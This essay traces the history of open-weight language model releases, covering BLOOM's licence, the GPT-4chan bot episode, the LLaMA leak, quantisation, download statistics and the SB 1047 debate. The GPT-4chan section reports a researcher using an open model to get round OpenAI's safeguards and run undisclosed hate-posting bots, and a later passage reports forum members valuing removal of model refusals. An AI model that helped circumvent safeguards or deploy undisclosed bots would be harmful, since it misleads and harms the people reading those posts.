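Cottier saw the releases by EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience as a reaction to other developers' secrecy. He expected such reactions to continue for at least five years, until about the end of 2027. This required at least one developer that could match the best models within a year and wanted to spread what it had built. Cottier gave that a 70% chance and thought Meta might be one, although it had taken two years to match GPT-3. Poorer researchers also had to be frustrated enough to create demand for such releases, which he thought 80% likely.

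He thought it more likely than not that this kind of openness would shrink substantially after five years. The leading developers might get so far ahead that nobody could copy them, or the developers who kept up might decide that the models had become too dangerous to publish.

Cottier's forecast has held up well with a year left to run. If anything, he expected open developers to be slower than they are. He would have counted a twelve-month lag as keeping up, and Mozilla now puts the average lag at about four months. In April 2026 Hugging Face posted introductions to two new open models, Google's Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V4. OpenAI published weights again in August 2025 but kept its strongest models private.

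Developers' motives have changed more than he expected. Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from companies, start-ups, research institutes and volunteer groups on four continents. Some wanted to widen access and promote open science, as EleutherAI and BigScience had. Others wanted to build up AI development in their own region or serve languages that existing models handle badly. Companies also hope to gain from other people's work. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company shared its Llama models because wider use would make them better. Developers with these motives would keep publishing even if OpenAI opened up completely, so reactive openness may fade without any slowdown in open releases.

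### BLOOM's licence

Meta restricted who could have OPT-175B, while BigScience let anyone have BLOOM but restricted how they could use it. BigScience wrote the Responsible AI License (RAIL), which forbids thirteen uses, such as harassing others, spreading falsehoods in order to harm them, and giving medical advice. Anyone who publishes BLOOM's text, including through automated bots, must make clear that a machine wrote it.

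These terms also apply to altered versions of the model. A company that fine-tunes BLOOM to draft French contracts and publishes the result must include the same prohibitions in its own licence and tell its users about them. If one of those users quantises the model and shares that version, they must do the same. The licence also covers a new model trained on BLOOM's output to imitate it, although that model contains none of BLOOM's weights.

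Free-software programmers call this technique copyleft. Some of their licences require anyone who distributes a modified program to give its users the same freedoms as the original. BigScience used the technique to pass on restrictions, which many open-source developers found hard to accept. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software forbids a licence from excluding any field of work, even a controversial one such as genetic research.

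Licences that restrict use also face practical objections. A product may contain hundreds of open-source components, and if each had its own list of forbidden uses, somebody would have to check every list. Broad prohibitions also rule out harmless projects. A clinic could not use BLOOM to draft advice to patients even if a doctor corrected every word. And a licence may do little to deter someone already willing to break the law against harassment or fraud.

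BigScience was willing to give up the name "open source" to keep these terms. The terms did not slow BLOOM's spread as a delay or gated access would have, since anybody could download the model on the first day. Developers still write their own terms. GLM-5.3, for example, came out in August 2026 under a special licence.

### GPT-4chan

A month before BLOOM's release, another open model caused the kind of trouble that BLOOM's licence was meant to prevent. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned GPT-J on 134.5 million posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous message site 4chan, where racism and conspiracy theories are routine. Academic researchers had already published the posts as a dataset.

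Kilcher called the result GPT-4chan and used it to run ten bots on the board. Mellor (2022) reports in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* that they made 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods, about a tenth of all posts there. Some users suspected a government agent or a team of people. The bots' blank posts, which imitated those of people who post only a picture, finally exposed them.

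On 3 June 2022 Kilcher explained the project in a video and put the model on Hugging Face, but he did not release the bots' code. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont, pointed out in Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) that OpenAI's safeguards would have prevented anyone from building such a bot with GPT-3, so Kilcher had to use GPT-J. Hosted access had worked as OpenAI intended, but EleutherAI's model offered a way around it. GPT-J was much weaker than GPT-3 but good enough to generate posts for /pol/. For this purpose, OpenAI's head start had lasted about a year, half as long as Cottier's figure for a full replication.

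Hugging Face at first left the model up but disabled the feature that let visitors try it on the site. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page, the user KCramer asked why Kilcher had let it make 30,000 unfiltered posts. In the same discussion, Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher in Adelaide, objected to giving everyone access to the model, but not to building or testing it, and recommended the system hospitals use to share patient data, in which applicants describe their research and sign an agreement.

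Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, replied that the company did not support the experiment but had thought the model useful for studying the risks. On 7 June Hugging Face hurriedly put the model behind a gate, and soon afterwards it blocked downloads altogether. Kilcher, writing as ykilcher in *Conditions for availability*, offered to accept warnings, registration or any other condition, but the staff blocked the model indefinitely because they could find no licence or gate that would limit it to research. The model had already been downloaded more than 1,400 times, as The Gradient (2022) reports.

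Kilcher defended the release partly as research. GPT-4chan had scored higher than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. But The Gradient noted that all these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version of the test, so a model could improve its score by forgetting what it had learned. Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, still credits Kilcher with showing that the test was a poor one, but he could have shown this without releasing the model to everyone.

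Kilcher also challenged his critics to name one concrete harm that people could not cause just as easily with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words. This argument from marginal risk is fairly good for experts, who could have combined GPT-J with the public dataset themselves. It is weaker for programmers with no experience of AI, because, as The Gradient replied, Kilcher had done several difficult steps for them. Os Keyes, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, told Vice that asking for proof of harm missed the point when the harm was so easy to foresee. A few days without a known victim was also weak evidence of safety.

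On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a public statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan. Vee records that it had 360 signatures by 5 July. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's best-known researchers, and staff of Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Antonis Papasavva, lead author of the paper that had made the 4chan posts available, also signed. The signatories acknowledged that there might be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as learning to detect it. They criticized Kilcher for posting hateful comments without disclosing that a bot had written them, and admitted that the field lacked norms for developing and deploying such models.

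Not everyone who disliked the project liked the letter. Dustin Tran, a researcher at Google, opposed the unrestricted release but thought that a mass condemnation of one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour", as quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*

Kilcher had answered most of these charges before the letter appeared. He told Vice that he was a YouTuber, not an academic, and that the project was a prank. In The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan's pile o' bile* (2022), he argued that people on /pol/ expect bots and foul language and had not been harmed. But he also said that if he had to criticise himself, it would mostly be for starting the project at all, and that he would look for work with better results for the community.

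### Enforcement once copies exist

Hugging Face could block GPT-4chan on its own website but not elsewhere, so the block hindered only casual visitors. A user had already put a copy on the Internet Archive, and others were sharing links. Hugging Face told Kilcher not to link to these copies from the model's page, and to delete the codes that people could use to check that a copy was genuine. It let him keep a link to his project website, even if that site explained where to find the model. Later, a company called Cynthia Systems announced on the same page that it would make backup copies of models that others might consider inappropriate.

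Public criticism works best on people who care what their critics think of them, as Leahy did in 2019. Kilcher, by contrast, joked on Twitter that AI ethics people were just angry that he had tricked them. Vee doubts that an "AI community" with agreed rules can exist when a few hundred university and company researchers are writing to thousands or perhaps millions of enthusiasts who can get the tools for free. Kilcher at least had a name and an audience to consider, which someone who posts anonymously does not.

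EleutherAI had published GPT-J under a standard open-source licence that did not forbid undisclosed bots. BLOOM's licence does, so it would have provided a legal argument against Kilcher. But to enforce such a term, a licensor has to learn of the breach, identify the person responsible and be prepared to sue. Kilcher had disguised his location so that the bots seemed to post from the Seychelles, and the public learned who ran them because he made a video about it.

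Websites can also limit who can post, whichever model wrote the text. Kilcher said that 4chan had blocked him and that his posting method would fail on most sites because they require a login. Such measures protect a site's readers without anyone having to withdraw the model's weights, although a more determined spammer would create accounts.

Developers have far more control before a release than after it. Linåker and colleagues found that most open projects have some formal governance, whether a company or a loose group of volunteers runs them. Most outsiders join only after release, so the people who write a licence or approve an access gate are few enough to agree on a delay. People who later download the weights need not join the project or follow its rules. Hugging Face had a chance to ask for a delay with GPT-4chan. Kilcher contacted the company a few weeks before publishing the model,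 when the company's access gate was not ready, and a staff member later wrote that they should have asked him to wait.

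## The LLaMA leak and how published weights spread

Meta also restricted access to its next family of language models, but the weights leaked after a week. On 24 February 2023 the company announced LLaMA, which came in four sizes from about 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Researchers in universities, governments, civil society and industry could apply for a copy, and Meta considered each application separately. The licence allowed research but not commercial use.

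People had more reason to want LLaMA than OPT-175B, which Meta had gated in the same way. Meta had trained LLaMA on more than three times as much text as OpenAI used for GPT-3, and reported that the version with 13 billion weights beat GPT-3 on most tests. At 16 bits per weight, that version takes up 26 GB and fits on one data-centre graphics chip, while OPT-175B takes up 350 GB and needs several.

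On 3 March a 4chan user posted a link for downloading the weights through BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also share pieces of it with others. There is no central server from which a company could have the file removed. Someone proposed adding the link to the instructions on Meta's GitHub page to save the company bandwidth. Meta kept approving researchers' requests for access and sent GitHub a copyright notice about a tool for fetching the leaked files, but people who already had copies kept sharing them. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risks before the release.

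### The first month of derivatives

Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, published llama.cpp on 10 March, a week after the leak. The program runs LLaMA on an ordinary laptop's processor. It stores each weight in about four bits, so the smallest model fits in roughly 4 GB of memory. Within days hobbyists had it running, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer that costs less than $100.

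LLaMA could continue a text, but Meta had not trained it to follow instructions. On 13 March researchers at Stanford announced Alpaca, which they had made by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 instructions and answers. They generated these examples with an OpenAI model for less than $500, and the training cost less than $100. They soon took their public demonstration offline, citing hosting costs and weak content filters. But they had published the data and the training code, and within days other programmers repeated the work on a single consumer graphics card. The Grover team had also published its training code while holding back its largest model, with a similar result.

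Vicuna followed on 30 March. Researchers from several universities spent about $300 fine-tuning LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared online. They had GPT-4 grade the answers and reported that Vicuna reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, though they called the test unscientific. LLaMA's licence did not let them pass on Meta's weights, so they published only the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's. Anyone who had LLaMA's weights could add these differences to them to get Vicuna.

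The leak probably helped people use these models more than it helped researchers create them. Meta meant to approve applicants like the Stanford academics, so Alpaca and Vicuna could well have appeared without the leak. But far fewer people could have run them, because Gerganov's program contained no weights and most hobbyists had no realistic chance of getting any from Meta.

Meta's licence continued to deter businesses after the leak let people get LLaMA's weights without Meta's approval. A student could ignore the ban on commercial use, but a company that sold a product built on the leaked weights risked a lawsuit. Meta dropped the ban in July 2023, when it published Llama 2 for anyone who accepted its terms, including most businesses. It is hard to tell whether the leak hastened that decision, because Meta also expected to gain from other people's improvements.

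### From upload to replacement

The work that volunteers improvised in March 2023 has since become routine. It starts when a developer uploads the weights to Hugging Face with a licence and a page describing the model. Some developers still restrict access through a gate. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found that gated models, including Meta's Llama series, were becoming more common but made up only a small share of downloads.

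Users then need a program that can run the model, called an inference engine. Each new design may arrange its layers differently, so somebody has to add code for it to llama.cpp and other engines. A developer that wants people to try its model on the first day sends the code to the engines' maintainers in advance. If it doesn't, volunteers have to work out the design themselves. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) read 662 discussion threads about 38 models on Hugging Face for *When Models Meet Users* and found that trouble running and deploying models was among the most common complaints.

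Longpre and colleagues describe a new layer of intermediaries who don't train large models themselves but quantise other people's, which shrinks the files, and repackage them. One of them, lmstudio-community, publishes copies that work in LM Studio, a program for running models at home. Its copies accounted for 16.4% of Hugging Face downloads of models that were less than a year old in August 2025, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own files. Many people therefore use a developer's model without downloading anything from that developer.

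Early users test the model on their own tasks and report the results, often within hours. They check the developer's benchmark scores, which may come from tests chosen because the model does well on them. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that he trusted only two evaluations of language models: a site where people vote on anonymous answers, and the comments on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. If the tests go well, other users fine-tune the model for particular jobs.

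Companies with spare servers also start selling access to the model, so people can use it without owning the hardware to run it. A permissive licence lets companies do this without asking the developer, and competition between them keeps prices low. Customers can use a service such as OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of many hosted models and bills for the text processed.

Hugging Face (2026) wrote in its spring report that interest in an open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. Another model then replaces it. A developer that uploads weights without working code may lose the first of those six weeks to bug reports.

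### Fitting a large model on a desktop

Quantisation does a great deal to decide who can use a large model. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in August 2026, has 753 billion weights, the same number that *AI Trends 2026-07* (2026) lists for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. There are eight bits in a byte, so the size of the file is easy to work out:

> size in gigabytes = billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

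| Bits per weight | Size of GLM-5.3 | What can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,506 GB | Nineteen data-centre chips with 80 GB each |
| 8 | 753 GB | Ten such chips |
| 4 | about 377 GB | Five such chips |
| about 2.3 | about 217 GB | One desktop machine with 256 GB of memory |

The desktop machine has about 39 GB left for its other software and for the text that the model is working on.

The saving comes from rounding. Suppose a group of weights lies between −0.6 and 0.6, and one of them is 0.31. Four bits allow 16 evenly spaced values, and the nearest to 0.31 is 0.28. Two bits allow only four values (−0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6), so the computer stores 0.2, and the error is more than three times as large. The average can be a fraction such as 2.3 bits because the file also has to record the range for each group of weights, and people who make these files usually keep the most sensitive layers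 at higher precision.

A model with hundreds of billions of weights can tolerate a surprising amount of this compression, but it does some damage, which whoever publishes the smaller file doesn't always measure. Many of the largest models run faster than their size suggests because they are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their weights for each piece of text. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion at a time.

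Longpre and colleagues found that quantised models rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025, in a sample of the most popular models. Quantised models run on cheaper hardware, so the cost of hardware does less to limit a model's spread. Quantisation also slows corrections, because somebody has to quantise each new version before people with small machines can switch to it.

### What r/LocalLLaMA's members want

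The best evidence on the people who do this work comes from Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, dating from 10 March 2023, the day llama.cpp appeared, to 30 January 2025. They used software to sort the posts into 56 topics, picked the 23 relevant to their questions, and selected the most-discussed threads from those. They left out threads that were only about closed models, consumer hardware or operating-system problems.

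The sample is small, and the paper gives its size as 134 posts in one place and 124 in another. One researcher labelled what each passage was about and discussed the labels with colleagues. No second person labelled the threads independently, so we don't know how far two readers would have agreed. Choosing threads by their number of comments also favours subjects that people like to argue about. The study is good evidence that certain views exist on the forum, but it cannot show how many members hold them.

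Members disagree about what counts as open source. Lee and colleagues use the term "purists" for those who defend a strict meaning, but the purists disagree with one another too. Some want the training data and code along with the weights, so that anyone could rebuild the model. Others think the code for running a model is enough, since ordinary software licences have never required a program's icons or other accompanying files to be open.

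Pragmatists care more about what they can do with a release. One called the source of a language model "economically useless" because hardly anybody can afford to retrain it, and valued the weights far more. They also saw little harm in licences like Meta's, whose commercial limits are far above what most users will earn. Several thought the community should be more grateful for what it gets for free. These members have strong reason to object when a developer withholds the weights, but little when it only keeps its data secret.

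Control was a common reason for running models at home. A company can change a hosted model without notice, and one member complained that such changes had broken their work. Another used a model in therapy and could not send patients' words to an outside server. Local models also make experiments cheap. One member calculated that processing eight billion tokens (short pieces of text) cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest hosted service.

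But another member calculated that a new Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself, compared with using OpenAI's models. The two calculations are compatible because the $20 excludes the price of the machine. Members also complained about difficult installation and poor performance in languages other than English, and many still used closed models for the hardest work.

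Most members in the sample were not worried about misuse. They argued that bad actors will exist whether or not models are available, and some opposed regulation such as California's SB 1047 partly for that reason. They regarded the ability to remove a model's refusals as an advantage, and one compared a heavily filtered model to "a dull knife that can't cut". They used altered models for horror stories and erotic role-play, among other things. People who worry about open weights may not join a forum devoted to them, so the finding is weak evidence about programmers in general. It does suggest that a developer who delays a release for safety reasons will get little sympathy from the people most eager for the weights.

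Some members worried that if trusted sites stopped hosting models, people would turn to a black market in files from unknown sources, which could carry malicious code. LLaMA's first weeks were somewhat like that, and the concern is a fair objection to rules that drive models off large sites without reducing demand for them.

The study also shows how volunteers spread a model whose maker lacked the computing power for further versions. One member posted WizardVicunaLM, a fine-tuned model that combined the methods of Vicuna and another LLaMA derivative, and described how it was trained. Commenters asked for other sizes. Without anyone organising the effort, several people donated computing time, trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights, and shared them in quantised form. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern elsewhere on the forum: someone posts incomplete work, others point out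 what it lacks, and a few of them supply it.

### Downloads and derivatives by country and developer

Chinese developers now lead in open models, but the size of their lead depends on which models one counts. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main language models published since ChatGPT. By March 2026, the Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for the American models and 163 million for the European ones. China had overtaken the United States only the previous summer. Longpre and colleagues counted every kind of model on Hugging Face, including image generators, and found a much narrower lead.

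| What the count covers | Period | Chinese developers' share | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of new models of every kind | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% (United States: 15.8%) | Longpre and colleagues |
| Downloads from Hugging Face | Year before the spring 2026 report | 41% | Hugging Face |
| Downloads of the main language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | about 56% | Lambert and Brand |
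| New derivatives of the main language models | February 2026 | 70% | Lambert and Brand |
| Text processed by popular open models on OpenRouter | January 2026 | 72.7% | Lambert and Brand |

Much of the difference comes from intermediaries. Longpre and colleagues attribute a third of recent downloads to users with no affiliation and nearly a quarter to international or online groups, and many of those files are repackaged company models. When a person downloads lmstudio-community's copy of a Chinese model, researchers can credit the download to either the repackager or the original developer. Lambert and Brand also leave out image generators and the small models that sort or search text, many of which are American and several years old.

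Among individual developers, Alibaba is far ahead with its Qwen models. Hugging Face published these figures in August 2026:

| Developer | Downloads in 2026 | Derivative models |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 2.045 billion | 151,448 |
| Google | 418 million | 82,506 |
| Meta | 227 million | about 58,000 |

Fortune (2026) reported the download figures for Google and Meta, and Darth Sahara (2026) reported Qwen's in *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам*. Constellation Research quoted Hugging Face as saying that Qwen had 2.6 times as many derivatives as Meta. People were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. By the end of November there were more than 170,000, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), so the pace had continued.

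Alibaba gave Fortune higher numbers, saying that its models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months and had more than 300,000 derivatives. Some of the extra downloads may come from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Derivative counts vary because uploaders label their work inconsistently. In its spring report, Hugging Face counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 if it included every model tagged with the Qwen name.

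### Why downloads are not users

Lambert and Brand define a download as any request to Hugging Face for a model's files. Many of these requests are automated. Programmers set up tests that fetch a model every time someone changes a piece of software, and they choose a small model because it downloads quickly. Longpre and colleagues give the example of OPT-125M, the smallest of Meta's OPT models. Hardly anyone uses it now, but the tests for vLLM, a popular inference engine, downloaded it.

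Download counts can also understate use. A company may download a large model once, keep the file on its own servers and serve a million customers from it. This would count as one download, the same as a student who tried the model and deleted it.

Download counts are a poor guide to how much each model is used, because automatic downloads inflate the counts for small models, while a large service may download a big model only once. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业*, on Hugging Face's summer report, attributes 83% of all downloads to date to models with under a billion weights and 1% to those with over 100 billion. Alibaba benefits from the inflated counts because it publishes many small models. In February 2026, six of its small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all models from Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, NVIDIA and OpenAI combined.

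Researchers have ways to reduce the problem. Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day. For their estimates of recent use they ignored any download of a model more than a year old, since old models stay in automatic tests long after people abandon them. Lambert and Brand compare like with like. They divide a model's downloads after a given number of days by the downloads that the tenth most popular model of similar size had at the same age:

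> relative adoption = downloads of the model ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age

For example, the 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 had about 2.4 million downloads after 30 days, compared with about 500,000 for the tenth-ranked model in its class, so its score was 4.8. A model with 400 billion weights might get the same score with a small fraction of the downloads. Scoring each model against its own class makes the comparison fairer, but the numbers still do not measure how many people used either model.

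### DeepSeek-R1 in 2025

DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest case of heavy use with fairly few downloads. The Chinese company DeepSeek published it in January 2025 under a licence that allows almost any use. R1 works through a problem in writing before it answers, as did OpenAI's o1, whose weights were private. DeepSeek also published smaller models trained on R1's answers, so people could run a similar model on an ordinary computer.

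R1 became the most-liked model on Hugging Face. Of all the models created in the year to August 2025, it was the most downloaded, with 2.8% of the total. By May 2026, Lambert and Brand had counted 24.8 million downloads of R1, more than for any other model with over 250 billion weights. The smallest Qwen3 model had 108 million downloads.

On OpenRouter, by contrast, R1 and DeepSeek's V3 together processed up to 75.6% of the text that customers sent to popular open models in June 2025. Most people could not run such large models at home, so they paid someone else to do it. By January 2026 DeepSeek's share had fallen to 31.1%, and a model that Xiaomi had released in December already had 27.2%.

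OpenRouter's figures have their own biases. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use them because OpenRouter has a limited range of models and customers, and because people tend to go there for models that are hard to get elsewhere. Lambert and Brand had data for only the ten most-used open models each month, so Meta's reported fall from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August means only that no Llama model was in the top ten. Still, DeepSeek's rise is probably too steep to be a measurement error.

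R1 also led other developers to publish more. According to Hugging Face, the search company Baidu published nothing on the site in 2024 and more than 100 models and other items in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent each published eight or nine times as many as before. Baidu and MiniMax had previously preferred to keep their models closed. R1's popularity thus made it harder for competitors to keep their models closed, which is roughly the opposite of the norm OpenAI had hoped to start with GPT-2.

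### How far endorsement drives adoption

Popular models get praise on forums and likes on Hugging Face, but that does not show that the praise made them popular, because a good, cheap model would attract both praise and users. Nobody has run an experiment that separates these explanations, so the best one can do is check whether praise or wide use came first and look at models that got one without the other.

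The order of events suggests that Chinese open models gained users because of their quality. The best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024 on the voting site that Karpathy trusted, and Chinese downloads took the lead about eight months later. Lambert and Brand argue that a small advantage in performance can produce a large one in adoption, because people choose the best model available by default. Meta had the most downloads in early 2025, but its reputation did not stop use of its models from levelling off after the release of Llama 4 that April.

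Early excitement is an unreliable guide to lasting use. After a week, MiniMax's M2.1 had more than four times the downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its class, but after 90 days it had fallen below that model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 instead rose from a score of 1.6 to 9.6. Likes mostly reflect early excitement. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B set a record with more than 13,000 likes in its first month, about two-thirds of the nearly 19,000 it had within three months.

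Price explains much of the move from closed models to open ones. GLM-5.2 had a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens, against $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and did better in a web page design test. In September 2026 Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a broad index of ability, at 60% of the price. In *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, 龙 describes companies that send simple tasks to cheap models and keep the expensive ones for difficult work. Opinion on r/LocalLLaMA probably has little influence on these cost decisions. But low prices do less to explain why someone picks one open model over another, since many are cheap.

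Licences and gates seem to matter less than the complaints about them suggest. Liu and colleagues found that access and licensing made up 28.3% of the topics in threads about text models, more than any other subject, and much of the trouble concerned Llama. Yet Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta gates, had 152.4 million downloads by May 2026, the most of any model in its size class. Lambert and Brand credit Llama 3's success partly to its permissive licence. Most people will fill in a form for a model they want, though forms may deter more users now that good ungated models are easy to find.

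Community endorsement probably has the most effect on which models volunteers choose to quantise, repair and retrain. Without their interest, WizardVicunaLM would have remained one person's experiment. For a small developer, their work can determine whether anybody uses the model. A large company can pay its own engineers to prepare the code and the quantised files, so the community's approval mainly saves it time. If it delays its weights by a few weeks, it can expect angry comments, but it will probably lose more users to a better or cheaper model released in the meantime than to the anger.

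## The 2023 pause letter and California's SB 1047

Two proposals in 2023 and 2024 would have set limits for the whole field, whereas OpenAI, Meta and BigScience had each set limits only on their own models. An open letter in March 2023 asked AI labs to stop training their most powerful models for six months. In 2024 a California bill, SB 1047, would have legally required developers of very large models to guard against catastrophes. Many developers of open models opposed both, although no open-weight model of the time was powerful enough to fall under either.

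### A pause in training

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) appeared on 22 March, eight days after OpenAI announced GPT-4. The institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If they could not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. More than 31,000 people signed. According to The Decoder, they included Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Emad Mostaque, a co-founder of Stability AI.

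The Future of Life Institute wanted to pause the training of models, not their publication. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), it explained that the call concerned "a very small pool of actors" and did not affect systems already on the market. A developer could have published the weights of a model as good as GPT-4 without breaking the pause. The letter addressed open weights mainly by asking for a way to track leaked models. It appeared less than three weeks after LLaMA's weights leaked.

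Open developers might have gained from a pause, since the leaders would have stopped advancing while everyone else worked on smaller models. The institute thought six months was too short for others to catch up. Meta had needed 23 months to roughly match GPT-3, which supports this view.

### LAION's petition and the joint statement

LAION, a German non-profit that works on open AI models, answered the pause letter within a week. Its *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) asked the European Union, the United States and other governments to build a public computing centre with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips. The petition compared the centre to CERN, the European physics laboratory. Researchers would run it and democratic institutions would oversee it. heise online's *Open-source AI* reported that LAION wanted the centre to produce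 open replicas of models like GPT-4 as quickly as possible.

LAION's petition called a slowdown "understandable but untenable". It predicted that companies and states would continue in secret while public researchers lost the chance to examine advanced models. Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder, told Sifted that legislating to slow down was "a lost battle" because models would become more powerful anyway.

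The worry about secrecy was reasonable, because the institute's letter asked for a verifiable pause without explaining how to verify it. The worry about public research was weaker, since academics and volunteers were not training anything beyond GPT-4 and would have remained free to study existing models during a pause.

LAION also proposed that recognised experts do the most dangerous research in safety laboratories rather than in the open, with graded security levels like those in biology. This is hard to combine with a promise to publish powerful models quickly, because someone would first have to find out which models belonged in the laboratories. The petition collected 3,627 signatures, according to openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), and Analytics India Magazine reported that its target was 10,000.

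A broader coalition signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in October 2023. The 1,821 signatories included Yann LeCun of Meta, Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Julien Chaumond of Hugging Face. Other signatories included Aaron Gokaslan, who had helped publish the GPT-2 replica as a student, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, and government ministers from France and Taiwan.

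The signatories accepted that people can abuse open models, but argued that people can abuse private ones too and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They thought openness would help independent researchers find harms, help regulators monitor large systems and let new developers enter the field. They also warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power in a few companies.

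Mozilla and its allies mainly opposed the idea that tight private control is the only way to protect society. One can reject that idea and still think a developer should test a model for three months before publishing its weights. The signatories agreed on the value of openness but not on how fast to publish, and they acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open models. Acknowledging this probably made it easier to gather so many signatories.

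### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered only models whose training both took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. If falling computing prices let a developer do the same training for $60 million, the bill would no longer cover a new model of that size. Starting in 2027, a state agency could change the operations threshold, but not the $100 million floor, which would rise only with inflation.

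Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut it down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

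The bill also adopted a version of marginal risk by excluding harms that came from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) credited the idea to researchers at Stanford and Princeton.

Wiener rewrote much of SB 1047 as objections came in. The April 2024 version was considerably harsher on open weights than the final one.

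| Provision | April 2024 | Final bill, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations, or expected to perform as well as such a model | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing costs |
| Fine-tuned versions | The original developer had to guard against their misuse, however much others had altered them | A person who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, costing over $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model |
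| Shutdown | All copies and derivatives in any person's possession | Only models and derivatives that a developer controlled |
| Standard for the safety plan | "Reasonable assurance" against hazards | Reasonable care |
| False statements to the state | Perjury | No new criminal penalty |

Several of these changes came on 15 August, a week after Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face complained in a joint letter that nobody knew what "reasonable assurance" meant. Calvin, who worked for a group that supported the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that people who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no duties, and that no agency could lower this limit. The limit was more than 16,000 times what the Stanford researchers had spent on Alpaca.

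### Whether the shutdown duty ruled out open release

The most damaging claim against the bill was that developers could not both publish weights and comply with the shutdown requirement. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* made this argument about an early version. The alliance, whose members include Meta and Stability AI, pointed out that a developer loses control of a model once somebody else downloads it, so a developer that must be able to stop every derivative cannot release the weights.

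The April text supports the objection. It defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on all computers in the possession of "a person", which included any individual or company. Taken literally, this would have covered computers belonging to people with no connection to the developer.

A developer could avoid the duty by showing that it could reasonably rule out any hazardous capability, including any that experts could bring out by fine-tuning. The AI Alliance thought few models, if any, would qualify for a similar exemption, because fine-tuning can add almost anything to a model. A California Assembly committee later proposed removing the exemption, which made the definition of a shutdown more important.

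In May, Wiener wrote that the duty ended once a developer had published the weights, and on 1 July he denied that the bill would effectively ban open releases. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in open-model companies, objected on 2 August that the bill's text limited the duty to what the developer controlled for derivatives but not for the original model.

The final bill removed this difficulty. It limited a full shutdown to the training of a covered model and to covered models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so the duty did not apply to copies that other people had downloaded. The claim that the shutdown duty made open release impossible was therefore fair in April, at least for models without an exemption, but false by the time the bill reached the governor.

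### Responsibility for other people's versions

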